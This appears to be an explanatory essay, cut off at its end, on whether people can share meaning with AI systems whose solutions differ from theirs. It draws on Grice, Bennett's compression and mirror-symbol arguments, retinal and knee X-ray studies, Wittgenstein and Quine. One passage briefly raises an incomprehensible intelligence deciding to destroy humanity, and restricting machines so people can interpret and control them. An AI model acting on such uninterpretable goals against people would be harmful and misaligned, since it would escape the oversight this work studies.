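# Can humans and advanced AI systems share meaning when they solve tasks in fundamentally different ways?

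## What it would mean to share meaning with a machine

Someone who knows every word of a remark may still have to work out what the speaker meant, usually by considering what the speaker was trying to achieve. Philosophers of language have long studied this problem, and artificial intelligence (AI) has made it a practical one. People now act on decisions that computer systems make, and many of these systems also produce sentences about their decisions. If a system reaches its decisions in a way that no person would, it is unclear whether a person can work out what those sentences mean, or even what "mean" amounts to in such a case.

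An eye doctor, for example, cannot normally tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, but a computer program can. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained one on 84,743 photographs, at a time when clinicians knew of no differences that would make the task possible. An earlier program from Poplin and colleagues scored 0.97 on a standard measure, meaning that it correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of photographs, one of a woman's retina and one of a man's, about 97 times in 100.

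A hospital might use such a program to catch mislabelled files, with a short explanation printed beside each verdict, such as "female, because of the vessels". A clerk reading this would know every word, but not which property of the vessels was at issue, whether the verdict would have been the same without it, or what to expect of the next photograph. A better explanation might solve the problem, but it may also go deeper. Michael Timothy Bennett (2021) argued in *Compression, The Fermi Paradox and Artificial Super-Intelligence* that communication requires two parties to construct similar solutions to similar tasks, so people might be unable to interpret a non-human intelligence at all.

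### What a speaker means

The usual starting point is *Meaning* (Grice, 1957). Paul Grice, a British philosopher, set aside the sense of "mean" in which spots mean measles, where the spots are evidence and nobody means anything by them. He was interested in cases like three rings on a bus's bell, which mean that the bus is full. The conductor means something by the rings and can be wrong, and Grice wanted to know what the conductor does to mean it.

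His answer has three clauses. A speaker means something by an utterance when she intends

1. that her audience come to believe it,
2. that the audience recognise this intention, and
3. that the audience come to believe it because they recognise the intention.

The second clause rules out cases like that of a man who leaves someone else's handkerchief at the scene of a murder. He intends the detective to form a belief, but he does not mean anything by the handkerchief, since his plan works only if the detective misses the intention. The third clause comes from a comparison between a photograph and a drawing. A photograph of his wife with another man will lead Mr X to a conclusion whether or not he thinks anyone wanted him to reach it, but the effect of a drawing of the same scene depends on whether he takes it as an attempt to inform him or as a doodle. Grice held that only the drawing means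 something in the conductor's sense.

Lecture notes from the University of Washington describe two of the best-known later responses to the account. P. F. Strawson added a fourth intention, that the hearer recognise the second one, and John Searle objected that meaning depends on convention as well as intention. Searle's point matters for machines that learn from human text, because they pick up a great many of its conventions whether or not they have intentions.

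The hospital program's bare verdict works like the photograph. The clerk can rely on it because it has been right before, without assuming that the program intends to tell her anything. The phrase "because of the vessels" is more like the drawing, since it helps her only if she can take it as an attempt to convey something in particular. Researchers disagree about whether a program can have intentions in Grice's sense, and about whether its words connect to anything beyond other words (the "symbol grounding problem"). Either way, the clerk has to find a reading of the phrase that fits what the program does.

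Grice's brief remarks on how hearers work out what a speaker means matter more here than his definition of meaning. A hearer assumes the normal usage unless there is good reason not to. If doubt remains, the hearer asks which reading would fit a purpose the speaker obviously has. For example, a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. Grice thought that people read actions in the same way, as when they see why a man is running away from a bull. This works because the hearer knows about fires and bulls and would want much the same things in the speaker's place. It is uncertain whether humans and machines share enough knowledge and wants to interpret each other this way.

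### Tasks, solutions and rationales

Three terms help state more exactly what is in doubt. A *task* is a set of situations and the decisions that count as correct in them. For the hospital program, the situations are photographs and the correct decision is the patient's sex. A *solution* is the rule or internal procedure a person or machine uses to reach correct decisions. A *rationale* is the reason for a particular decision, given the solution that produced it.

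The terms come from Bennett, who introduced his definitions of intent, task and solution in *Symbol Emergence and The Solutions to Any Task* (2021) and later gave them a mathematical form. In Bennett (2023), *On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors*, a task is a triple ⟨S, D, M⟩. S is the set of situations and D the set of correct decisions. M is the set of "models", each of which is a statement that permits exactly the correct decisions in those situations. In symbols, a statement *l* belongs to M if

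Z_S ∩ Z_l = D,

where Z_S contains every decision that is possible in the situations of S, and Z_l contains everything that *l* allows. Nothing in the definition limits M to one member. A task can have many solutions, and someone who sees only the correct decisions cannot tell which of them produced the decisions.

Suppose, in a toy version of the eye task, that male eyes in all the hospital's photographs have longer vessels and a darker area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. One program answers "male" when the vessels are long, and another when the area is dark. They agree on every photograph, but their rationales always differ. A new photograph with long vessels and a pale disc area would reveal the difference, because only the first program would answer "male". If the clerk thought the first program used the second program's rule, she would have predicted its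 answers correctly until then, but only by luck.

### How a network comes by its solution

Most programs of this kind are neural networks, and nobody writes their rules down. A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps, arranged in layers, with adjustable numbers called weights. A photograph goes in as a list of pixel values, each layer multiplies, adds and passes its results to the next, and the last layer gives a score. Training compares that score with the right answer, computes an error L, and shifts every weight *w* a little in the direction that reduces the error (*w* becomes *w* − η·∂L/∂*w*, where η is a small step size). The errors shrink over many repetitions. The network's *representation* of a photograph is the pattern of activity that the photograph produces in the layers between input and output. The word also applies to the pattern of activity by which a brain encodes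 what the eyes see. Photographs with similar patterns tend to get similar scores. Training rewards correct answers, regardless of whether the patterns match anything that people notice or have a word for. A language model learns similarly, by predicting the next piece of a text, so when it explains a decision, the explanation is another output of that training, not a readout of its internal workings.

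### Three ways in which solutions can differ

The mildest difference is one of method. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, used a formula that sorts eyes by sex from 42 measurements: four angles of the main blood vessels, the angle between the optic disc and the centre of vision, how oval the disc is, and four colour values at each of nine places. The formula weights each measurement, adds up the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 (masculine) and 1 (feminine). Doctors don't examine eyes this way, but they can see or measure all 42 features and read off the weights, so anyone willing to work through the calculation can find the rationale for any decision. The team learned from such formulas that women's discs are more oval, their vessels run closer to the centre of vision, and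 the colour around the disc is greener.

The formula was right for 80.4% of people over 40. Yamashita and colleagues compare this with the 97% they quote for neural networks and suggest that their own measurements miss something. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the networks' figure is the ranking score described above and comes from different photographs. The networks could still plausibly be using something else, and Yamashita and colleagues write that the features behind the networks' predictions "remain elusive", even with heat maps marking the parts of the image that mattered most.

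This is a difference in features, in which the machine responds to properties that people do not perceive, or perceive and ignore. Pointing out a feature helps if people have ignored it, but not if they cannot perceive it. In *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries*, researchers used networks to generate hypotheses about how male and female eyes differ and confirmed five on new data, including longer and more branched vessels and a darker area around the disc in men. They then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists, who had been guessing at chance level, like a group of non-experts, and who did much better after the training. So people can see at least some of the differences between male and female eyes, though perhaps not all. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) reports that networks could also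 tell the sex of patients with diabetic eye disease, and suggests that the disease itself may leave different traces in men and women. Other networks recognise a patient's race from chest X-rays, which nobody had known to be possible, according to *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023).

Sometimes the machine has solved a different task from the one it was set. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays to "predict" whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, and the networks did so with surprising accuracy, although knees carry no such information. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* attributes the result to "shortcut learning", the use of accidental patterns in the data. One possible shortcut is the clinic where the X-ray was taken. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024)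 found that patients and their outcomes differed a good deal between clinics, so a network that can recognise the clinic can make better guesses about the patient. Hill, quoted in Healthcare in Europe, said the algorithm could even learn the year of the X-ray. Anyone who looks for the network's reasons in the anatomy of the knee will find none or, worse, will accept a false one.

When a network succeeds for no visible reason, it can be hard to tell from outside whether it is using unfamiliar features or solving another task. Testing it in new situations helps. If it distinguishes beer drinkers from abstainers by recognising the clinic, it should fail when everyone was X-rayed in the same room on the same machine. A network that has found a real difference between eyes should keep working elsewhere, and Korot and colleagues note that the prediction of sex from retinas held up on an independent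 group of patients with different characteristics. This is fairly good evidence that the eye networks and the doctors are at least working on the same task.

### Three degrees of shared meaning

Meaning can be shared to different degrees. The weakest is *coordination*, where each side can rely on the other's signals to reach its goals. *Translation* also requires that a person can replace the signal with a human expression that applies in the same cases. With a *shared rationale*, the person also understands why the solution works and can extend it to new cases. This is a working distinction that neither Grice nor Bennett makes. It is useful because evidence for one degree is easily mistaken for evidence for the next.

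Suppose the hospital's program attaches a tag of its own, "pattern 12", to some photographs. The clerk notices that when the program disputes a file with this tag, the file is nearly always wrong, so she checks those files first. Her corrections go back into the program's training, and it makes fewer errors. The clerk and the program each do better by using the other's signals, so they coordinate without translation. She has no idea what pattern 12 is, but she uses it as evidence, much as a doctor uses spots.

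Then an ophthalmologist compares the tagged photographs with the untagged ones and finds that the tagged ones are exactly those in which the area around the disc is darker than a certain shade. From now on, "dark surround" can replace "pattern 12" without causing errors. This gives them a translation but no shared rationale, because neither of them knows why a dark surround should have anything to do with sex. If the hospital starts to photograph children, they cannot say whether the tag will still be useful.

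Yamashita and colleagues offer a possible rationale for the retinal case. Their formulas do worse on young children than on adults. For children of about eight and a half, the paper gives 63.2% in one place and 56.3% in another; for those of eleven and a half, it gives 73.1%. Since the bodily differences of puberty usually begin at around ten, the team suggests that sex hormones may shape the retina, though it calls its interpretations hypothetical. Someone who understood the solution this way could predict where it should fail before seeing any new photographs, which a list of matching cases does not allow. For the retina, then, people have coordination, part of a translation, and a guess at the rationale.

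The example also shows why a translation can pass every check so far and still be wrong. Two solutions can agree in every situation anyone has tried, as the long-vessel and dark-disc programs did, so a phrase that matches the machine's signal in those situations may match it for the wrong reason. Only cases where the possible reasons would lead to different signals can show which reason is right, and someone must think of those reasons before constructing the cases.

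### What different kinds of evidence can show

Several kinds of evidence bear on how far people can share meaning with machines. Philosophical arguments about interpretation can help settle whether the idea of a speaker nobody could ever interpret is coherent, but not whether anyone has built one. Mathematical proofs can establish that coordination or translation must be possible under stated assumptions, but they apply to real machines only as far as those assumptions fit. Measurements that compare networks with people show how far the two respond to the same features. They are weaker evidence about method, because two solutions can share all their features and still combine them differently. The most direct evidence about method comes from taking a network apart and tracing the steps of its computation.

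Experiments with human learners test whether people can acquire a distinction that a machine has found. The 26 ophthalmologists did, and their improvement is evidence of translation, but they could have learned to sort the photographs without knowing why the features differ. Finally, people in science, mathematics and games have used a machine's result before anyone could explain it. These cases show how long coordination can precede a shared rationale. They are also a skewed sample, because a result nobody could use is unlikely to have been written up.

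## The argument that communication needs similar solutions to similar tasks

Bennett approached the question through the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the high estimated probability of life elsewhere in the universe and its apparent absence. *Compression, The Fermi Paradox and Artificial Super-Intelligence* starts with an imagined non-human intelligence in our region of space that emits signals by radio or something similar and tries neither to contact people nor to hide from them. Bennett asked why people might have failed to notice or interpret the signals, and thought the answer would also apply to an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's.

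### The argument of 2021

A model trained only on text learns which words go together, and one also trained on images can connect the word "cup" with how a cup looks. Bennett doubted that this would be enough for "politics" or "ex-wife", and proposed that words also encode *intent*, meaning a goal the speaker is pursuing. In his account, an organism's body, surroundings and compulsions, such as hunger and pain, together define its task. A person's task is roughly to live as a human being, and the things they try to do on a given day are subgoals within a solution to that task.

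A hearer has to work out which subgoal lies behind an utterance. According to Bennett, hearers assume that the speaker conceives of the world as they do, and look for a subgoal that would have led them to behave in the same way. Someone who sees a stranger wave an empty bottle in the desert infers that the stranger is thirsty, because she would want water there herself. Bennett concluded that two agents can communicate only if they have approximately the same solution. They need similar experiences from which to build symbols, and those experiences must matter to them in similar ways. Otherwise the hearer will infer the wrong goal.

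A non-human intelligence may face a different task and arrive at a different solution. An event could then mean one thing to it and another to us, which is the familiar problem of translation, or the event could mean something to only one side. Bennett found the second possibility more interesting, because a solution also guides attention, and people filter out much of what is irrelevant to their goals. They might mistake the intelligence's signals for mindless behaviour or not notice them. They would not be interested in the content itself, but it could still have consequences they care about. Bennett's example is a decision to destroy humanity for incomprehensible reasons.

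He called the theory behind this the *mirror symbol hypothesis*, after mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when an individual performs an action and when it watches another perform it. In *Intensional Artificial Intelligence*, Bennett and Maruyama (2021) suggest that symbols could work in a similar way. An agent with something like human pain would connect the word "pain" with its own experience both when it used the word and when it heard someone else use it. They offer this as a hypothesis, and they describe the role of mirror neurons in empathy as speculation.

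### Signals that look like noise

Data compression gave Bennett a further reason to expect trouble. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a signal is the length of the shortest program, including the decoder, that reproduces it. A signal compressed to this length has no discernible pattern, because a pattern would allow further compression. Random noise has no pattern either, so an observer without the decoder could mistake the signal for noise.

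He then applied the same idea to solutions, some of which generalise to new situations better than others. At one extreme, the *extensional* solution lists every correct decision, while at the other, the *intensional* solution states only what those decisions have in common. For chess, the extensional solution would be a list of every possible game and the intensional solution would be the rules. Bennett and Maruyama identify the intensional solution with intent, since a player who intends to win has a condition in mind, not a list of winning games. They also point out that anyone with the rules could reconstruct the list, so the rules compress it without loss.

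Bennett expected a superintelligent machine to find intensional solutions and thought that these would probably be among the most compressed. By analogy, only one straight line passes through two points, but infinitely many more complicated curves do. If the machine's solution was that compressed, he argued, its rationale might be uninterpretable for the same reason a compressed signal is. The more intelligent party would then have to communicate in terms that the less intelligent one could follow. A machine with human-like sensors, body and compulsions, placed in a human environment, might arrive at a solution similar enough to ours. But people might have to restrict how it constructs solutions, and so impair its thinking, to guarantee that they could interpret and control it.

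### The formal version of 2023

Two years later Bennett judged this account "too vague to be of significance for engineering", partly because it relied on an undefined measure called weakness. He rebuilt it from a few definitions:

- The environment is a set of *states*. A *program*, in a special sense of the word, is anything that is true in some states and false in others, such as "it is raining here".
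- A *vocabulary* is a finite set of programs. An organism's vocabulary represents its brain, body and local environment, and limits what it can comprehend.
- A *statement* is a set of items from the vocabulary that can all be true together.
- The *extension* of a statement *l*, written Z_*l*, is the set of all statements that contain everything in *l*, with or without additions.
- The *weakness* of *l* is the size of its extension, |Z_*l*|. A statement that commits to little is compatible with a great deal, so it is weak.

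A task consists of the situations, correct decisions and models described earlier. Bennett also treats each task as a symbol in the sense used by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. For Peirce, a symbol joins a sign, the thing it refers to, and an "interpretant" that links the two. In a task, the situations are the signs, the decisions are their effects on the organism, and the models are the interpretants.

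An *organism* has a vocabulary, a set of experiences drawn from its past decisions, and a symbol system, which contains every task that shares a model with at least one of those experiences. Its other two parts are a function that attaches feelings to symbols and a function that ranks symbols by preferences, which arise from those feelings.

These parts are enough to state how a hearer *o* ascribes intent to a speaker. Let ζ be *o*'s record of the occasions on which the speaker caused *o* to decide differently. Then

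Γ = the tasks in *o*'s vocabulary that share a model with ζ,

K = the tasks in Γ that *o* prefers most,

γ = the weakest task in K.

The hearer takes γ to be the speaker's goal. The procedure puts her own preferences before weakness because she uses them to estimate the speaker's preferences. Every candidate comes from her own vocabulary, so she cannot ascribe a goal that she cannot represent.

Bennett also explains why organisms would use this ability to communicate. An organism that can predict another will try to manipulate it. If two organisms try to manipulate each other, and each expects this of the other, their interactions resemble a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each could gain from a single betrayal but both do better over time by cooperating. Cooperation may then be rational, at least for some goals. For example, two dogs can hunt together while competing for a mate. Over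 many encounters, cooperation would favour symbols that work similarly for everyone, and conventions would grow into language. Bennett's account of meaning keeps Grice's three clauses, but the speaker intends the hearer to use a roughly equivalent symbol rather than to form a belief.

Bennett lists five conditions for comprehending meaning:

1. The organisms can affect one another.
2. They have similar feelings.
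3. They have similar experiences, so that their symbol systems contain roughly equivalent symbols.
4. They have similar preferences, which lead each to the right conclusion about the other's intent.
5. They are "reasonably performant", which means roughly that their preferences are as rational as natural selection would require.

### Two ways to sort mushrooms

A toy example (not Bennett's) shows how the procedure can go wrong. A robot and a person are gathering mushrooms. Some mushrooms have an ultraviolet mark that the robot's camera can detect but the person can't see. So far, every red mushroom has had the mark and no brown one has. The robot has taken the brown mushrooms and left the red ones, beeping for each one it left. The person assumes that the beep means "red".

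| Mushroom | Seen so far | Colour rule | Mark rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, marked | Yes | Leave | Leave |
| Brown, unmarked | Yes | Take | Take |
| Brown, marked | No | Take | Leave |
| Red, unmarked | No | Leave | Take |

Suppose the robot's vocabulary has eight items. Six of them describe a case: red, brown, marked, unmarked, take and leave. The colour rule is an item that is true whenever the robot takes a brown mushroom or leaves a red one, and the mark rule is true whenever it takes an unmarked mushroom or leaves a marked one. With four kinds of mushroom and two possible actions, there are eight complete cases. (Counting only complete cases, and ignoring fragments such as "red" on its own, keeps the sums simple.)

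The colour rule and the mark rule each allow four of the eight cases. Two of the four possible decisions about the mushrooms seen so far were correct, and each rule allows those two and excludes the other two. Both rules are therefore models of the task. They are equally weak and equally short, so neither weakness nor length favours one over the other. A statement that requires both rules at once is also a model, but it allows only two cases and would leave the robot no permitted action for a brown mushroom with a mark.

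The person's vocabulary contains only red, brown, take, leave and the colour rule. She can distinguish four complete cases, of which the colour rule allows two. The mark rule is not among her candidates. When the robot beeps at a brown mushroom and leaves it, she may decide that the robot is faulty, or invent a separate purpose for the odd case. Similarly, Bennett expects that when an organism's preferences are unlike ours, people may ascribe many different intents to it, or fail to realise that there is an organism.

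The person and the robot can still coordinate. If the mark is a sign of poison, she can safely eat whatever the robot has put in the basket without knowing how it chooses.

### How similar the two sides have to be

The argument moves from how people usually interpret one another to what communication requires. Hearers plausibly start by assuming that others are like them, as Grice's remarks about the man and the bull suggest. But Bennett's conclusion holds only if no other method works, and the mushroom gatherer has another method. She can notice that colour no longer explains the beeps, guess that the robot detects something she cannot see, and borrow a camera that displays ultraviolet light as blue. She can then translate the beep as "blue on the screen". Her eyes have not changed, but the screen shows her blue exactly when the mark is present. Bennett's definition seems to allow for this,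 since a vocabulary covers the local environment as well as the brain and body.

Instruments help only if someone suspects what kind of thing to look for, and a network may rely on a combination of thousands of pixel values that no existing device displays. Bennett (2024) notes in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* that a larger vocabulary also makes learning harder, because the number of possible policies, his later word for models, grows exponentially with the vocabulary. A person who could register every distinction that a network makes might still be unable to find the rule among them.

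It is also unclear how much similarity the argument requires. In 2021 Bennett asked for "approximately the same solution", but that year Bennett and Maruyama wrote that loosely shared signs, referents and interpretants are enough, since people communicate effectively even with dogs. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024) states that no two organisms have the same vocabulary, because that would make them the same body. On that view, all communication, even between two people, takes place despite some difference in vocabulary. The 2023 paper assumes that one could measure how similar two symbols are and set a threshold for rough equivalence, but it gives neither the measure nor the threshold.

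Whether communication needs similar solutions depends largely on what counts as communication. A dog and its owner coordinate well and can probably translate a few signals, such as the one for dinner. If that counts, little similarity is needed, and a machine trained on human writing might already have enough. If communication requires a shared rationale, dogs and their owners don't achieve it, and it becomes more plausible that the two sides need similar solutions. Coordination alone probably doesn't require them. Research on goal-oriented communication has shown that two parties can sometimes reach a goal without a common language, as long as one of them can check progress toward it.

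### Whether better solutions are harder to read

A compressed file looks like noise to anyone without the software to decompress it. *Non-random structures in universal compression and the Fermi paradox* (Gurzadyan and Allahverdyan, 2016), which Bennett cites for his claim about signals, accepts that an ideally compressed message would likewise look random to anyone who did not know the code. But it adds that ideal compression is impossible in principle, because no procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, the length of a string's shortest description. If one could, the phrase "the first string of length *n* that has no description shorter than *n*" would be a short description of that string, which is a contradiction. Messages compressed by practical methods can therefore keep some detectable order.

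They propose several tests for it, including one that compares the distribution of values in a sequence with what chance would produce. They tried this test on artificial sequences of 10,000 numbers that mixed random and regular parts in varying proportions, and its results tracked those proportions. This is some evidence that the test can detect regularity, but a well-compressed message would be harder to detect. Someone who detected a pattern would also still have much to work out before they could read the message.

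The step from compressed signals to compressed solutions is weaker, because a short theory can be easy to grasp. The digits of π look random, yet a short program generates them, and a student can learn how it works. The program is easier to understand than the digits, just as the rules of chess are easier to understand than a list of every game. Bennett and Maruyama presented the intensional solution as a basis for explainable AI. In their view, systems such as the language model GPT-3 cannot explain their decisions because they have only correlations and no rationale. An agent with an intensional solution would have a rationale, and might be able to convey it if the agent also had human-like compulsions.

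If a superintelligent machine's rationale is hard to follow, the terms it is written in are a more likely reason than its brevity. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the computer that runs the program, and changing computers can add the length of a program that translates between them. This addition is negligible for a very long signal. But for a short theory in unfamiliar terms, the translation may be much longer than the theory, and a person would have to learn all of it. The compression argument therefore leads back to the problem of missing vocabulary.

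Bennett's later work also casts doubt on the assumption that better solutions are more compressed. Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, asks which of the models that fit the known cases is most likely to fit a larger task. He assumes that all tasks expressible in the vocabulary are equally likely. The probability that a model generalises is then

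2^*a* / 2^*b*,

where *b* is the number of possible decisions outside the known situations and *a* is the number of those that the model allows. Each additional decision that it allows doubles the probability. In the mushroom example *b* is 4, for two unseen kinds of mushroom and two actions. The colour rule and the mark rule each allow two of these decisions, so each has a probability of 4/16, or one in four. The statement that requires both rules allows none of them and has a probability of one in sixteen.

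The formula does not include a model's length, and a shorter model can be less likely to generalise. Bennett's example uses an invented vocabulary of eleven items with six complete statements, in which {*z*} and {*j*, *k*} are both models of the same task. The first is shorter but allows only two of the six statements, while the second allows four and is therefore more likely to generalise. Bennett concludes that compression is neither necessary nor sufficient for the best chance of generalising.

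Bennett also ran a small experiment with binary arithmetic. In each trial, a program saw some of the 16 possible examples of addition or multiplication, derived both a weakest and a shortest model from them, and used each model to reconstruct all 16. After 14 examples of addition, the weakest model succeeded in 68% of trials and the shortest in 24%. For multiplication, the figures were 46% and 21%. After only six examples of addition, the rates were nearly equal, at 11% and 10%. Bennett's later papers describe the results as a 110–500% improvement, but the weakest model's published success rates are 1.1 to 5 times the shortest model's, which is an improvement of 10 to 400%. These are toy problems, and the proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely.

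Taken at face value, the result breaks the link the 2021 argument relied on, because the solution that generalises best need not be the most compressed. Bennett partly restored the link a year later. He pointed out that the length of a statement depends on which items the vocabulary contains. If the robot had a single item for "both mushroom rules hold", the two-item statement would shrink to one item and allow exactly the same cases. With an item for every possible condition, all rules could be equally short. But real vocabularies are finite, and Bennett argues that engineers and natural selection both favour vocabularies in which versatile rules take simple forms. Weak rules would then tend to be short, though only in the vocabulary of the system that uses them.

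Compression has more support outside Bennett's framework. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* examines Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which favours hypotheses with short programs, whereas Bennett treats all tasks alike. It finds that choosing the shortest description is not equivalent to this method, but that compression almost always gives optimal prediction. Whether this result or Bennett's is more relevant depends on which tasks actually arise, and the result on compression would be more relevant in a world with simple regularities. In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) no longer treats simple forms and weak constraints as rivals. He writes that a system can seek both, and expects AGI to combine several approaches. A capable machine may therefore have fairly compressed solutions, but this is not guaranteed,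 and the codes that machines develop among themselves are sometimes less compressed than they could be.

A less capable machine is not necessarily easier to understand, which weakens the case for cognitive impairment. The networks trained on knee X-rays were far from superintelligent, but they were still hard to interpret. Restricting a machine to features that people can recognise is more promising. The retinal formula is restricted to 42 such measurements, though this appears to make it less accurate. If Bennett had this kind of impairment in mind, the proposal is reasonable, but it restricts the machine's vocabulary and has little to do with intelligence in general.

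### The demand for similar feelings

Bennett concludes from his five conditions that language models do not mean anything by what they produce. He compares them to a mirror. A cat may attack its reflection because it does not realise it is looking at itself, and people ascribe motives to a model's sentences because those sentences reflect human writing. Users of ELIZA, an early chatbot, made the same mistake when they attributed feelings to it. Bennett accepts that the meanings people find in a model's output can be useful, even though nobody intended them.

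He adds that training may not produce weak representations, because a model could instead learn a separate rule for each view of a thing, as if every reflection in a hall of mirrors were a different object. In February 2023 he gave Microsoft's Bing Chat the name and location of a little-known person who had several professions and hobbies, and it wrongly concluded that several people of that name lived in the area. One error by one early system is limited evidence about language models in general, but the main argument does not depend on it.

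The main argument is about feelings, and its conclusions follow largely from its definitions. In Bennett's formalism, a situation means something to an organism when the organism can attach feelings to the symbols involved, and two symbols are roughly equivalent only if the associated feelings are similar. Under these definitions, a system without feelings cannot mean anything, and organisms with dissimilar feelings cannot mean the same thing. Someone who thinks that words get their meaning from a community's use of them, or from causal links to the world, will not accept the definitions, and the formalism contains no independent argument for them.

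Bennett's claim that language models mean nothing at all is also hard to reconcile with other parts of his account. He allows that reward functions may simulate feelings, if one sets aside the question of conscious experience, and developers do train language models with rewards based on human preferences. He replies that copying human preferences is not the same as having feelings that drive behaviour, and that nobody has yet reproduced the complex balance of human feelings. Both points may be right, but they suggest that the difference between models and people is one of degree.

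Bennett and colleagues later gave this requirement a deeper basis. They start from *valence*, the attraction or repulsion that a state has for an organism shaped by natural selection. On their account, an organism forms categories to anticipate what will help or harm it, rather than first dividing the world into objects and then deciding which are good for it. This is why they write that "death grounds meaning". To communicate meaning, an organism would also need a model of itself as a cause of events and a model of how others see it. They argue that modelling itself as a cause already involves subjective experience, so a machine that truly communicated meaning would have to be conscious.

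This makes the 2021 thesis more demanding. It also gives a plausible history of how living things came to mean anything, but it does not rule out other routes to meaning. The 2025 survey keeps the basic picture, in which a body implies goals, and body, goals and environment together form a task.

*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies Bennett's framework, now called Stack Theory, to systems built on language models. It adopts Bennett's postulate that a moment of experience can be real only if all the physical conditions that make it up occur together within a certain window of time. This postulate concerns consciousness and doesn't change the claim that communication needs similar solutions. But the paper also notes that nobody can directly observe whether an artificial agent has such an experience. So if shared meaning required similar feelings, people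 could not establish that they shared meaning with a machine just by checking that its signals worked, that their translations held in new cases, and that they could predict where its solution would fail.

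## Philosophical arguments about interpreting a foreign mind

Bennett's hearer can attribute to a speaker only goals that she could represent herself, so she will misread a speaker who is foreign enough. Philosophers discussed this difficulty long before there were machines to interpret, using examples such as Wittgenstein's talking lion and Quine's linguist, who must translate an unknown language without a dictionary. They disagree about whether interpretation could ever fail completely.

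### The talking lion

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote, "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." He gave no argument for the remark. In the lines before it, he described a visitor to a country with entirely strange traditions, who can master the language and still not understand the people there. "We cannot find our feet with them," he wrote, and he added that this is not because we don't know what they say to themselves.

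Readers usually explain the lion through Wittgenstein's phrase "form of life", roughly the shared activities and reactions that give words their use. His example in *Philosophische Untersuchungen*, the German and English edition of the same book, is hope. He says a dog believes its master is at the door, but asks whether it can also believe he will come the day after tomorrow. He thinks only a creature with a language can hope, because hope belongs to "this complicated form of life". Words also depend on agreement. People mostly agree about which flowers are red, and Wittgenstein asks what right we would have to call their words colour words if they didn't. A lion's judgements might not match ours often enough for us to learn its words.

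Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a talking lion is not very convincing as a claim about lions. Lions get hungry and protect their young, and people who study animals learn a good deal from their calls and postures. If Wittgenstein was right that only language users can hope, a lion that could talk would also have a life more like ours than real lions do.

Wittgenstein's remark about the lion may instead have been aimed at the idea that understanding someone means knowing what goes on inside them. Schroeder's *God, Lions, and Englishwomen* sets it beside Wittgenstein's comment that God could not have seen whom we were speaking of by looking into our minds. A lion that reported everything in its mind would still puzzle us, because we would have to understand the reports. A complete record of a network's activity would leave us in a similar position, since on its own it is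 a list of numbers.

Sandis (2015), in *If Some People Looked Like Elephants and Others Like Cats*, contrasts Wittgenstein's public optimism about knowing other minds with his private pessimism about understanding other people. In both, according to Sandis, Wittgenstein assumed that understanding a person differs from understanding the meaning of their words. Wittgenstein's example of a strange country supports this, since the visitor knows the language but still doesn't understand the people. Perhaps, then, we could translate everything Wittgenstein's talking lion said and still not understand why it said it.

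Wittgenstein also suggested that people who think our own concepts are the only correct ones could make other concepts intelligible by imagining that some very general facts of nature were different. For example, someone who imagines a forest where only ultraviolet marks distinguish the poisonous mushrooms can see why the mushroom robot would have a signal for those marks. The method works as long as a person can imagine the relevant facts.

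### Several translations of one word

The American philosopher W. V. Quine asked what evidence a translator has. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has studied, a situation he called *radical translation*. A rabbit runs past, someone says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". She tests her guess by saying "gavagai?" in various situations and noting when people agree.

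However, wherever there is a rabbit there are also attached parts of a rabbit, and brief stages in a rabbit's life. People who meant "attached rabbit part" by "gavagai" would agree and disagree in exactly the same situations as people who meant "rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but she would first have to translate "the same as". If she translates it as "part of the same rabbit as", the answers also fit "rabbit part". With enough such adjustments, she could write two complete translation manuals that both fit everything the people are disposed to say but are incompatible with each other. Quine concluded that translation is *indeterminate*, meaning that no fact makes one manual right and the other wrong.

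A brown mushroom with a mark can show the mushroom gatherer that the robot isn't using her colour rule, and more testing can settle many other worries about machines in the same way. Quine's problem is different because his two manuals agree on every possible case, so no further test could decide between them. If a translation only has to apply in the same cases as the original, both manuals succeed, at least for whole remarks such as "There's a rabbit", and Quine argues that there may be nothing more for a translation to get right.

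Critics have replied that combinations of words narrow the choice of translations. If "gavagai" meant a rabbit part, speakers should accept "white gavagai" when they see a brown rabbit with a white tail. If they refuse, "rabbit" looks like the better translation. A defender of Quine can translate "white" as "belonging to a white animal", but each change of this kind makes the translation manual more contrived. Whether that counts against the manual depends on whether simplicity is evidence of what people mean or, as Quine thought, only a convenience for the translator.

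Quine considered only behaviour because, he argued, children have nothing else from which to learn a language. Researchers can also look inside a machine, but the extra evidence may still fit more than one interpretation, since several different circuits can explain the same network.

### Davidson's case against untranslatable languages

Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, turned Quine's project into *radical interpretation*, in which the interpreter works out a speaker's beliefs and meanings together because she can't establish either alone. When the mushroom robot beeps at a brown mushroom, the beep may not mean "red", or the robot may mistakenly believe that the mushroom is red.

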